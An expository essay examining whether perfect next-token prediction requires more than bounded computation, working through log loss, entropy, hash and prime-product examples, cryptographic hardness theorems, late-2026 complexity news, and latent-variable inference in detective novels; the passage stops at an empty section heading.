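# Whether optimal next-token prediction demands capabilities beyond any bounded mind

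## What it means to predict text optimally

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train it on a large collection of mostly human writing, adjusting it to give more probability to whatever came next. Suppose the collection includes a list of hashes, each followed by its plaintext, the text it was computed from. A hash is a short code that is quick to compute from a text but infeasible to reverse. A few lines of code can therefore produce the list, but predicting each plaintext requires working it out from the hash. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used this example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) to argue that predicting human text can require more than human intelligence (GPTs are OpenAI's language models). Does perfect prediction then require abilities beyond any mind with limited computing power,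 and does it matter if no real system predicts perfectly?

### Tokens and bits

A model predicts tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Byte-pair encoding, the usual way of choosing tokens, starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often, makes that pair a new symbol, and repeats. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates this with the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, and writing d for ab gives dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, and writing e for dc gives ede. On web text, the same procedure turns an alphabet of roughly a hundred characters into a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

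Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to each token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. The penalty for a prediction is its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the actual next token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, and halving the probability adds one bit. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2, 10 bits if it was 1/1024, and infinite if it was 0.

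Suppose that in a weather diary, "Today it was" is followed by "sunny" half of the time, "cloudy" a quarter of the time, and "rainy" and "windy" an eighth of the time each. A predictor that assigns exactly these probabilities loses 1 bit on sunny days, 2 on cloudy days and 3 on the others, for an average of 1.75 bits. A predictor that assigns each word a probability of 1/4 loses 2 bits every day. A third predictor that assigns 13/16 to "sunny" and 1/16 to each of the other words loses only 0.3 bits on sunny days but 4 bits on all others, for an average of about 2.15. It correctly gives the most likely word the highest probability, but its average loss is still higher than that of the predictor that treats all four words alike.

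*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) uses arithmetic coding, a standard technique, to turn any next-token predictor into a file compressor. The compressed document is at most two bits longer than the predictor's total log loss on the original, so a predictor with lower loss makes smaller files.

### Why the average loss has a floor

Write P(x) for the probability with which the source, meaning whatever process produces the text, comes out with x, and Q(x) for the probability that the model gives to x. The model's average loss is the sum, over every possible x, of P(x) · log(1/Q(x)). Since 1/Q(x) equals 1/P(x) times P(x)/Q(x), the logarithm splits in two, and so does the sum:

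average loss = Σ P(x) · log(1/P(x)) + Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

The first sum is the entropy of the source, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between source and model. In the diary, the entropy is 1.75 bits, and the KL divergence is 0.25 bits for the even-handed predictor and 0.40 for the bold one.

KL divergence is never negative because ln z is at most z − 1 for any positive number z. Setting z = Q(x)/P(x) and averaging over the source shows that the average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)) is at most the sum of the Qs minus the sum of the Ps, which is at most zero. KL divergence is the negative of that average, so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only when Q and P agree everywhere. Entropy is therefore the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach on the source, however much computing power it has, and the KL divergence is the predictor's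 excess loss. Mazor and colleagues call a model δ-optimal when its excess loss over complete documents is at most δ.

The step from tokens to complete documents is the chain rule of probability. The probability of a document is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on to the end:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

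Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens. A document whose three tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has probability 1/64 and a loss of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. (The rule also works from the last token to the first, so a perfect predictor has the same total loss in either direction.) Excess loss adds up in the same way. Baptista and colleagues show that the KL divergence over whole sequences is the sum of the average KL divergences at each position. None of these terms can be negative, so a model that does badly on the plaintexts in a list of hashes cannot make up for it with an average loss below the entropy elsewhere.

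A perfect predictor still cannot foresee random events. On a transcript of fair coin flips, it assigns heads and tails a probability of one half each and loses 1 bit per flip for as long as the transcript runs. A predictor that puts 90 percent on heads loses 1.74 bits per flip on average. More computing power would not reduce the loss below 1 bit, since the text before a flip contains no information about the flip.

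Yudkowsky imagines somebody making up nonsense words, and a mind that has read the person's entire social media history and assigns 20 percent probability to the correct next word, "mongo". That would be a loss of 2.3 bits on a word that looks random. The perfect predictor could do this well only if the history contains traces of how this person invents words; otherwise it would spread its probability over many possible words. A critic in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* compared foreseeing a person's random errors to foreseeing lottery numbers. The comparison is fair for real randomness, but not for hashes followed by their plaintexts. When only one plausible plaintext fits a hash, the hash determines what comes next, and a predictor lacks only the computation to find it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* makes the complaint that classical theory, through entropy, measures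 missing information but ignores missing computation.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) objects that Shannon's information theory, from which entropy comes, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

### Three things that "optimal" can mean

The *unbounded optimum* is the predictor that gives the source's true conditional probabilities, with no limit on computation, so its excess loss is zero. Baptista and colleagues show that minimising the loss recovers these probabilities if the family of models is rich enough to include them. For hashed text, the difficulty lies entirely in meeting that condition.

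The word "source" is also ambiguous. Baptista and colleagues suggest thinking of P as defined by all the text now on Earth. Taken literally, this makes the unbounded optimum a lookup table. If a hash occurs in only one document, the plaintext that follows it there can be predicted with certainty, without breaking the hash. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* noted that, in the strictest sense, everything a model writes would then be an error. The argument about hashes needs a source that keeps producing documents with new hashes, so that memorization doesn't help.

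The *bounded optimum* is the predictor with the lowest loss among those that fit a stated limit on computing time or size, so it depends on the limit chosen. Mazor and colleagues require a model to compute its next-token probabilities in polynomial time (explained below). A limit can also be more concrete, such as the number of layers in one network. Yudkowsky observed that GPT-4 had perhaps 200 serial steps to predict each token of text that people had spent hours or days writing. When the true probabilities cannot be computed within the limit, the bounded optimum has excess loss, and it does best to treat what it cannot work out as if it were random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses the term "time-bounded entropy" for the part of the data that stays unpredictable to an observer with limited time.

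Then there is *the predictor that training actually finds*. Developers do not have the source, only a finite sample from it, and they minimise the loss on that sample by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the numbers inside the model in whatever direction lowers the loss on a few examples. Baptista and colleagues describe the result as an approximate minimum. Developers often stop early or add penalties on purpose, to keep the model from fitting its sample too closely. Nothing in the procedure guarantees the bounded optimum. If the trained model obeys the same limit, and all three predictors face new text from the source, their average losses stand in a fixed order:

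entropy = loss of the unbounded optimum ≤ loss of the bounded optimum ≤ loss of the trained predictor

Much of the dispute over Yudkowsky's post comes from shifting between the unbounded optimum and real, limited predictors. Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the task on which GPTs train is harder than being an actual human, which is reasonable to say of the unbounded optimum. In the same post, he concedes that GPT "obviously" won't predict the factors of large numbers, but that concerns real predictors.

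The critic who brought up lottery numbers replied that neither people nor models try to predict with unlimited resources. The critic added that human brains also predict sensory signals, and that without a limit on resources this task is as endless as predicting the internet. A comparison of difficulty therefore needs to specify a level of performance for each task, and "harder than being a human" compares flawless prediction of text with an ordinary human life. Yudkowsky granted that the two tasks do not differ in this way when solved perfectly. He said he wrote the post to dispute a narrower belief, that a system trained to imitate human text cannot become smarter than the people who wrote it.

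Another commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* saw no reason to think that existing architectures, at a realistic size and with realistic amounts of data, could ever come close to perfect prediction. This objection concerns the bounded optimum and the trained predictor, so it can be entirely right without affecting the claim about the unbounded optimum. But it doesn't successfully defend the narrower belief either. To refute that belief, Yudkowsky needs only a trainable predictor that lowers its loss by using an ability humans lack, even if it can't crack hashes.

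### Functions that are easy to compute and hard to undo

Whether there is a gap between the unbounded and the bounded optimum, and how large it can be, is a question for cryptography. Cryptographers call a computation *efficient* if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. For an input of length 100, n³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ, the number of n-bit strings, is about 10³⁰. The definition is broad, since n¹⁰⁰ also counts as polynomial, and it describes how the number of steps grows rather than what a particular machine can do.

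A *one-way function* is one that an efficient algorithm can compute but no efficient algorithm can invert, except with negligible probability. Inverting it means taking the output for a randomly chosen input and finding some input that gives the same output. "Negligible" means that as the input length n grows, the chance of success eventually falls below one over any fixed power of n, such as 1/n². Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, and inverting it means factoring the product.

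A *hash* function turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Its designers want it to be easy to compute and infeasible to invert. The definition of a one-way function does not strictly apply to a single hash function, because the fingerprint's length never grows. "Infeasible" here is a practical judgement, based on the fact that nobody has published a way to invert it much better than trying one plaintext after another.

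A *pseudorandom generator* is an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. Such generators show how large the gap between the two optima can be. Suppose one stretches 128 random bits into a million. The seed determines the output, so the output has at most 128 bits of entropy, and the unbounded optimum loses at most 128 bits on average over the whole string. If the generator is secure, an efficient predictor can do little better than guess, so it loses close to a million bits. Cryptographers have proved that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

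Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though Mazor and colleagues call it a widely held conjecture and much of modern cryptography depends on it. A proof would settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can always quickly find one. If it can (P = NP), one-way functions do not exist. But P ≠ NP is not known to imply that they do, because it would mean only that some problems are hard in the worst case, and a one-way function has to be hard to invert on random inputs.

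P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that AI had not publicly broken any widely used encryption. They also quote the cryptographer Nicky Mouha as saying that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic had just proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a proof of P ≠ NP itself now felt "not far". Aaronson also expects new algorithms to break some of the cryptographic systems in use today. If one broke SHA-256, lists of SHA-256 hashes would no longer be a good example, but the conjecture would survive as long as some other function stayed hard to invert.

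## Hashes and prime products, which are easier to write than to predict

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. He argues that the difficulty of this task doesn't stop at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it. His first examples are two lists that probably exist somewhere on the web. One has the product of two primes on each line, followed by the primes themselves, and the other has hashes and their plaintexts.

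Whoever made the list of products started from the primes. They could quickly multiply 83 by 97 and write "8051, 83, 97", putting the product before its factors. A predictor reading from the left has seen only 8,051 when it has to assign a probability to 83, so it can be confident only if it can factor 8,051. Trying small primes is enough here, but nobody has published a method that would factor the product of two random 300-digit primes on an ordinary computer within a lifetime. Yudkowsky concludes that a predictor may need more intelligence than whatever generated the text.

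He contrasts this with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces samples and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. A discriminator is one kind of *distinguisher*, the general term for a test that tries to do this. Even a discriminator that can compute hashes would not force the generator to recover a plaintext from its hash. The generator could pick a plaintext, hash it and print the hash first, just as the person did, and every pair would be genuine. A next-token predictor is scored only on pairs that somebody else made, so it has to give high probability to the plaintext that this person happened to pick.

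Yudkowsky does not calculate how much a predictor loses on such a list, or on which part of it. A small example shows how large the loss is, and that most of it falls on a different part of the list than his account suggests.

### Eight letters and a 256-bit hash

Suppose a script picks eight lowercase letters at random, computes their SHA-256 hash, and prints the hash and then the letters. The hash is 64 hexadecimal characters of 4 bits each, or 256 bits in all. There are 26⁸ possible strings of letters, about 209 billion, so the letters have log₂ 26⁸ ≈ 37.6 bits of entropy. The hash adds none, because the letters determine it. The pair therefore also has 37.6 bits of entropy, which is the average loss of an optimal predictor with unbounded computation.

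Nearly all of that loss comes at the beginning of the hash. The unbounded optimal predictor can compute the hash of every possible plaintext, so after each character it can rule out the plaintexts that no longer fit. Its loss on the first character is 4 bits, and about a sixteenth of the plaintexts remain. After nine characters, about three wrong plaintexts remain along with the right one, and after twelve, the chance that any wrong one remains is below one in a thousand. The loss on the other 52 characters and the eight letters is close to zero.

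A predictor that cannot relate the hash to the letters must treat the hash's 64 characters as random, so it loses 4 bits on each, or 256 bits. It loses another 37.6 bits on the letters, for a total of 293.6 bits, of which 256 are excess loss.

A hypothetical predictor between these two can invert any complete hash, but it treats the characters as random while the hash is still coming in.

| Predictor | Loss on the hash | Loss on the letters | Total | Excess |
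|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded optimum | 37.6 bits | 0 | 37.6 bits | 0 |
| Inverts complete hashes only | 256 bits | 0 | 256 bits | 218.4 bits |
| Cannot relate hash and letters | 256 bits | 37.6 bits | 293.6 bits | 256 bits |

Cracking the finished hash saves only 37.6 of the 256 excess bits. The other 218.4, about 85 percent, come from predicting the hash itself. Yudkowsky leaves them out when he describes the hard part as getting from the hash to the plaintext. To save them, a predictor has to use the fact that only 209 billion of the 2²⁵⁶ conceivable hashes can occur, and work out which of those match the characters so far.

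The total excess does not depend on the plaintext. A predictor that sees no connection pays for the hash and the plaintext separately, while the unbounded optimum pays only for the plaintext, so the difference is always the 256 bits of the hash. What the plaintext's entropy changes is where the excess falls. With 27 random letters (about 127 bits), roughly half falls on each part. With 100 random letters (about 470 bits), some 2²¹⁴ plaintexts share each hash, and the hash looks random even to the unbounded optimum, which loses about 256 bits on it and the remaining 214 on the letters. The limited predictor loses all 470 on the letters. In that case the whole excess does fall on the plaintext, as the informal argument has it. (These figures treat SHA-256 as if it gave every plaintext a random hash, which is roughly how its designers want it to behave.)

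Eight letters are also too few to prevent a brute-force search. A computer that hashes ten billion plaintexts per second can try all 209 billion possibilities in 21 seconds. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that the argument needs a plaintext with enough entropy. Twenty random letters easily meet that requirement, since the same computer would need about 63 billion years to try every combination. The hash must also come before the letters, because a predictor that reads the letters first only has to compute their hash.

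Prime products spread the loss differently. Suppose a text gives the product of two random 1,024-bit primes, each about 308 digits long, then the smaller prime, then the larger. About one in 710 numbers of that length is prime, so it takes about 1,013 bits to specify one such prime and about 2,026 to specify a pair without regard to order. The unbounded optimal predictor loses those 2,026 bits on the product and nothing afterwards. A predictor that treats the product as an ordinary number of its length loses only some 20 bits more, because such products are fairly common among numbers of that length. It can then lose up to about 1,000 bits on the smaller prime, but it loses nothing on the larger one, which it can find by division. The informal account is therefore right in this case, since nearly all of the excess loss falls on the first factor.

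### A theorem about every efficient predictor

The figures for the limited predictor assume that it finds no connection between the hash and the letters. A cleverer predictor could perhaps find part of the connection. Mazor and colleagues prove that, for one closely related kind of document, no efficient predictor can find much of it if one-way functions exist.

Each document consists of g(x) followed by x, where x is a random seed of n bits and g is a pseudorandom generator that stretches it into 2n bits. The document is 3n bits long, but the seed determines everything in it, so its entropy is n bits. A predictor that treats every bit as random has a loss of 3n bits, which exceeds the entropy by 2n bits. The theorem is that, for any constant ε above zero, every efficient autoregressive model (next-token predictor) has an excess loss of at least (1 − ε)n bits once n is large enough. So an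 efficient model cannot avoid about half of the naive predictor's excess.

The proof shows that any model with an excess loss below (1 − ε)n could be used to distinguish the generator's output from random strings. Excess loss is never negative at any position, so such a model's excess on g(x) alone would also be below (1 − ε)n. The entropy of g(x) is at most n, since it comes from an n-bit seed, so the model's average loss on g(x) would be below (1 − ε)n + n = (2 − ε)n. But no predictor can average less than 2n on a truly random string of 2n bits. The model's average loss would therefore be lower on pseudorandom strings than on random ones, and a test could use this difference. The test adds up the model's log loss over a 2n-bit string and answers "pseudorandom" if the total is at most 2n − c, where c is some fixed number.

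This test seldom classifies a random string as pseudorandom. The model's probabilities for all 2²ⁿ strings sum to one, so the average probability is 2⁻²ⁿ. A loss of 2n − c means a probability 2ᶜ times the average, and at most a fraction 2⁻ᶜ of the strings can have a probability that high.

The test outputs "pseudorandom" more often on the generator's strings. The loss is never negative and averages less than (2 − ε)n, so it exceeds 2n − c on at most a fraction (2 − ε)n/(2n − c) of those strings. (If a non-negative quantity averages 3, it can exceed 4 at most three quarters of the time.) As n grows, this bound approaches 1 − ε/2, so the test outputs "pseudorandom" on at least about ε/2 of the generator's strings.

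With ε = 0.1 and c = 5, the test picks out at most 3.1 percent of random strings and, for large n, just under 5 percent or more of pseudorandom ones. The gap is small but does not shrink as n grows, and the test is efficient because the model is. By definition, no efficient test can distinguish a pseudorandom generator's output from random strings with such a gap, so the model cannot exist.

This proof doesn't use the seed. All of the guaranteed excess comes from the first 2n bits, which come before the seed, just as most of the excess in the eight-letter example fell on the hash. Mazor and colleagues included the seed to make the documents easy to compress. A compressor has access to the whole document at once, so it can drop g(x) and keep only the n bits at the end, from which the decompressor recomputes the rest. No compressor could do better on average, yet the documents are hard to predict.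 Mazor and colleagues also show that next-token predictors match, to within 2 bits, compressors that keep documents in alphabetical order. Storing only the seed breaks that order, because the documents sort by g(x) and their compressed versions sort by x.

In the theorem, Mazor and colleagues allow a model to start with any stored information whose size is polynomial in n. This can include a trained model's weights, so even unlimited training does not help as long as the weights and the running time stay polynomial. Letting the model reason privately before each token does not help either, if the reasoning stays within the same limit.

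One-way functions are also nearly necessary for the result. Suppose there are none, not even functions that are hard to invert only at infinitely many input lengths, rather than at every large one. Then, as Mazor and colleagues explain using a 1989 result by Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby, any process that writes documents efficiently has an efficient next-token predictor that imitates it with an error of at most one over any chosen polynomial. Yudkowsky's two lists would no longer show a difference in kind between writing and predicting, and neither would any other text that is easy to write, though an efficient predictor could still be enormously slower than the writer.

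### Factors and formulas

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" as an example of a hard prompt. A computer can factor that eleven-digit number with at most about 224,000 trial divisions, so the task becomes hard only for much longer numbers. Cao and Vempala define a source that picks two random primes of a set length and writes a sentence stating their product and then the factors. A program that composes the whole sentence before printing any of it can reproduce this source exactly and efficiently. It draws random numbers until it has two primes, multiplies them, and writes the product and factors into the sentence.

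Cao and Vempala assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can factor a random product of this kind with more than 1 percent probability once the primes are long enough. They conclude that the output of every efficient autoregressive model, which generates text from left to right, is then at a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the source. Statistical distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. They reason that a model close to the source could be used to factor the product by giving it the sentence up to the word "are" and letting it continue.

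The proof doesn't address the possibility that the model mostly writes products it can factor. A model's chance of factoring a random product from the source is at least the square of its overlap with the source, where overlap is one minus the statistical distance. If the distance were below 0.99, the model would factor more than one random product in 10,000. Cryptographers usually assume that the chance of success becomes negligible as the primes get longer, which rules out that success rate for long primes. Under the 1 percent assumption, this calculation guarantees a distance of only 0.9. The conclusion therefore stands, but on the stronger and more standard assumption.

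A distance of 0.99 need not mean a high log loss. A model that gave every true sentence a hundredth of its proper probability, and gave the rest to false ones, would be at distance 0.99 with an excess loss of only 6.6 bits per document. The theorem about pseudorandom strings is much stronger for log loss, because its excess grows in proportion to n. The factoring result adds that the difficulty comes from the order of work, since the same efficient computer can write the sentences perfectly if it may choose the factors first.

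Lin, Jaech, Li and colleagues (2021) found a similar limit in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, starting from logic rather than cryptography. Consider documents that consist of a logical formula, such as "(a or b) and (not a or c)", followed by a choice of true or false for each variable that makes the whole formula true. Checking whether a document is correct is quick. But after reading the formula, a predictor has to give "true" a positive probability as the first variable's value if some solution starts that way, and zero probability if none does. Deciding whether such a solution exists is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Lin and colleagues assume that no family of polynomial-size circuits solves such problems, which is somewhat stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. Under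 that assumption, efficient autoregressive models cannot get these probabilities right, however much data and computation go into training, unless the number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

Lin and colleagues assume less than the existence of one-way functions that resist the same circuits, and they also conclude less. Their result guarantees that a model goes wrong on some formulas, but those formulas could be so rare that the model's average loss stays close to the entropy. Hashes and prime products support Yudkowsky's claim better because the typical document is hard to predict, not just the worst one. Lin and colleagues also describe models that escape the limit by giving something up. One kind first chooses a hidden value and then writes text that depends on it. It can easily write a list of hashes, as the person with the script did, but it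 has no quick way to compute the probability of a text that somebody else wrote.

### What "any bounded mind" can mean

These theorems describe families of documents that get longer as n grows, rather than SHA-256 or primes of 308 digits specifically. They show that a bounded predictor falls short at some sufficiently large n, but not how large. A model could predict perfectly at every length up to a million and fail only at greater lengths without contradicting any of them. And at any one length, some bounded predictor succeeds. A program of a few lines can recover twenty random letters from their SHA-256 hash, given enough time. Even for a seed of 256 bits, a finite computer could try all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, though nobody could build it.

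The claim that perfect prediction takes abilities beyond any bounded mind can be read in two ways. It could mean that every mind whose resources grow only polynomially meets documents too long for it to predict well, though how long differs from mind to mind. The theorems support this reading, given their assumptions. The claim is false if it means that there is a particular list of hashes which no bounded mind could predict.

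The step from predictor to distinguisher still works at fixed sizes. Suppose a model predicts the output of a specific generator, which stretches 128 bits into 256, with an excess loss below 64 bits. Its average loss on the 256 bits is then below 192 bits. A test that answers "pseudorandom" whenever the loss is at most 248 bits gives that answer for fewer than 0.4 percent of random strings and more than 22 percent of the generator's. The model could therefore be used to distinguish the generator's output from random bits, with a test no slower than the model itself. If cryptographers have reason to think that no computer of a given size can do this, they have the same reason to think that no model running on that computer predicts the output well, though that reason is a record of failed attempts rather than a theorem.

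The kind of computer matters as well as its size. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method by which a large quantum computer could factor in polynomial time. A predictor running on such a machine could read a product of two 308-digit primes and then state the factors, so prime products are beyond efficient minds only if those minds are not quantum computers. Hashes are harder for quantum computers, because the best general quantum method only reduces the number of tries to its square root. Doubling the entropy of the plaintext makes up for that, provided the hash is long enough. The theorem about pseudorandom strings could also cover quantum predictors, on the stronger assumption that some generator resists quantum tests.

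### Where the hardness assumptions stand in December 2026

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a human or a machine. He argues that a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and that nobody has a good approach to this. Aaronson wrote a week earlier that a proof felt near, but he also expects that P ≠ NP, giving it a probability of 96 percent in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

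That figure had moved twice within a month. It fell from 97 to 95 percent after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in late October. The hypothesis held that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a restricted form of the problem with logical formulas, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly. It does not run in polynomial time, so P ≠ NP and one-way functions remain possible, but it disproves a hardness assumption that researchers had relied on for years to prove many results in complexity theory.

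It also made no practical difference. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version of the algorithm does only exhaustive search until the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could hold in memory. This case is a reason for caution in drawing conclusions about actual hashes from theorems about growing n, because a statement about growth can change from true to false without affecting any input that will ever exist.

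Aaronson went back up to 96 percent after 23 November, when the same two companies proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proofs concern the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is the sum of all the products that can be formed by taking one entry from each row, with no two in the same column. The determinant is the same sum with some of the products subtracted, and it is easy to compute. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic proved that any algebraic circuit, which uses only additions and multiplications, needs a size of at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) to compute the permanent of an n × n table, where c is a constant. This bound grows faster than any polynomial, but not by much. For n = 1,024 and c = 1, it is about three million, compared with about one million for n². The best known method takes around 2ⁿ steps.

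The result is encouraging for hashes and prime products, but only distantly related to them. VP ≠ VNP does not rule out a program that inverts a hash, because such a program can use operations other than addition and multiplication. Even P ≠ NP might mean little in practice because, as Fortnow points out, it could be true even if existing programs solve every case people care about.

News about deployed encryption bears more directly on particular functions. On 2 December, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to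 move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government has not said which systems the discoveries affect. The public therefore can't tell whether they affect any hash function.

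One set of findings is public, and it concerns lattice problems, which are leading candidates for staying hard even for quantum computers. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), reports that Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for some problems on lattices with extra algebraic structure. Against the current US standards, the algorithm would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far out of practical reach. But larger versions of these standards would gain quantum security much more slowly than cryptographers had believed, and CIRG expects improvements to the algorithm soon. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for lattices without the extra structure.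 That is mildly good news for one-way functions, which don't need that structure.

The lack of a published attack on SHA-256 is weaker evidence of its security than it was a year ago, because the most capable attackers may not publish what they find. Aaronson is "virtually certain" that AI companies are holding back at least one major result in cryptography, though he is much less sure what it is. Soghoian, citing Reuters, wrote on 7 December that the NSA had already halted AI research on cryptography at the companies and had proposed rules for future work.

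If a language model broke SHA-256, Yudkowsky would lose an example but gain support for his conclusion. As one commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* noted, such a model would already be doing something the people who wrote its training data could not.

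## Inferring the hidden causes of a text

Lists of hashes and prime products make up a tiny share of human writing, so a model could fail on all of them with little effect on its average loss. Yudkowsky's second argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* applies to ordinary prose. What people write depends on facts that precede the writing, such as the outcome of an experiment, the plot an author has in mind, or a pupil's misunderstanding of arithmetic. The writer works from these facts, but the predictor must infer them from the text so far. Yudkowsky credits the idea to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who described text as the shadow of the processes that cause it.

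Sutskever used the example of a detective novel in a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang the day after GPT-4 came out, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the criminal. Sutskever argued that the better a model predicts the next word, the better it understands the novel. He made a stronger claim in 2019, quoted in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, that a model that can predict the name "must have figured out" who did it. The author doesn't need to figure this out, because an author can choose the murderer first and then write clues to fit. A script that prints hashes has the same advantage, since it starts from the plaintext.

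### Averaging over the possible causes

A latent variable is a hidden fact about how a text came about that affects the text without appearing in it. Write z for its value. The probability of the next token is then

P(next | past) = Σ_z P(next | z, past) · P(z | past)

The sum runs over every possible value of z. P(z | past) is the posterior, the probability of that value given the text so far, and P(next | z, past) is the probability of the next token if that value is the true one. The formula holds for any source because it only splits the next token's probability into separate cases. After each new token, Bayes' rule updates the posterior by multiplying the probability of each z by the token's probability under that z, then rescaling the results to sum to one.

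Suppose a novel has three suspects, Archer, Bell and Cole, who are equally likely to be guilty at the start. A muddy footprint turns up in half of such novels in which Archer did it, and in a quarter of those in which Bell or Cole did. Later, an alibi clears Cole but has no bearing on the other two.

| Text so far | Archer | Bell | Cole | Optimal average loss on the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening chapter | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.58 bits |
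| After the footprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.50 bits |
| After the alibi | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.92 bits |

When the evidence in a text leaves its cause uncertain, the best prediction reflects that uncertainty. Just before the detective names the murderer, the optimal predictor gives "Archer" a probability of 2/3 and "Bell" 1/3. It loses 0.58 bits if the name is Archer and 1.58 if it is Bell, or 0.92 on average over all novels that read the same up to this point. A predictor that ignores the clues loses 1.58 on average. One that treats the case as solved, with 99 percent on Archer and 1 percent on Bell, loses 2.22, which is worse than ignoring the clues.

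Sutskever's "must have figured out" is therefore too strong as a claim about a single novel. A predictor can name the murderer by luck, and even the optimal one may assign the right name a probability of only 2/3. The latent variable is also the author's choice rather than a fact about a real crime. If detective novelists seldom make the most obvious suspect the murderer, the optimal predictor assigns Archer a lower probability, though this convention would not be evidence in a real case. A model could lower its loss on the last page a good deal by learning such conventions. To show that a model follows clues, one would need to test it on new novels where the conventions don't favor any suspect, and find that the clues still improve its predictions.

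### Which hidden facts matter

The optimal predictor needs the posterior only to the extent that it affects later text. If nothing in the rest of the book depends on whether Archer plays the piano, the predictor can ignore the question. But a hidden fact can affect later text without affecting the next token.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A source repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random digit, and the reader starts at an unknown point in the cycle. If the first two digits are 0 and 1, the reader must have begun at the start of the cycle, so the next digit is random and the one after it is certain to be 0. If the first two digits are 1 and 0, the reader could be at either of two equally likely positions, one followed by 0 and the other by 1. After either pair, the next digit is equally likely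 to be 0 or 1, but a reader who kept only that probability would lose the information needed to predict the digit after it.

The formula determines the best prediction but not how to compute it. A predictor could produce the same probabilities without listing any causes. It would still have to treat two texts differently whenever their likely continuations differ, and the posterior's only role in the formula is to make that distinction.

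Yudkowsky's examples of science papers and news reports fit this scheme, with what happened as the hidden fact. Scientists writing a results section have already run the experiment, whereas a predictor has only the introduction and the methods. Yudkowsky suggests that perhaps no human would be smart enough to predict the next event in some news stories. That may be so, but a smarter predictor would gain more on some stories than on others. A report from Burgos that the sky went dark on the evening of 12 August 2026 follows from the orbits of the Earth and the Moon, so being able to compute eclipses helps to predict it. No such ability helps with a report of that week's lottery numbers, because they can't be inferred from earlier text. Knowing more about the world therefore helps to predict reports, sometimes even beyond what any person knows, but the formula alone does not show where it stops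 helping.

### Mistakes and made-up words

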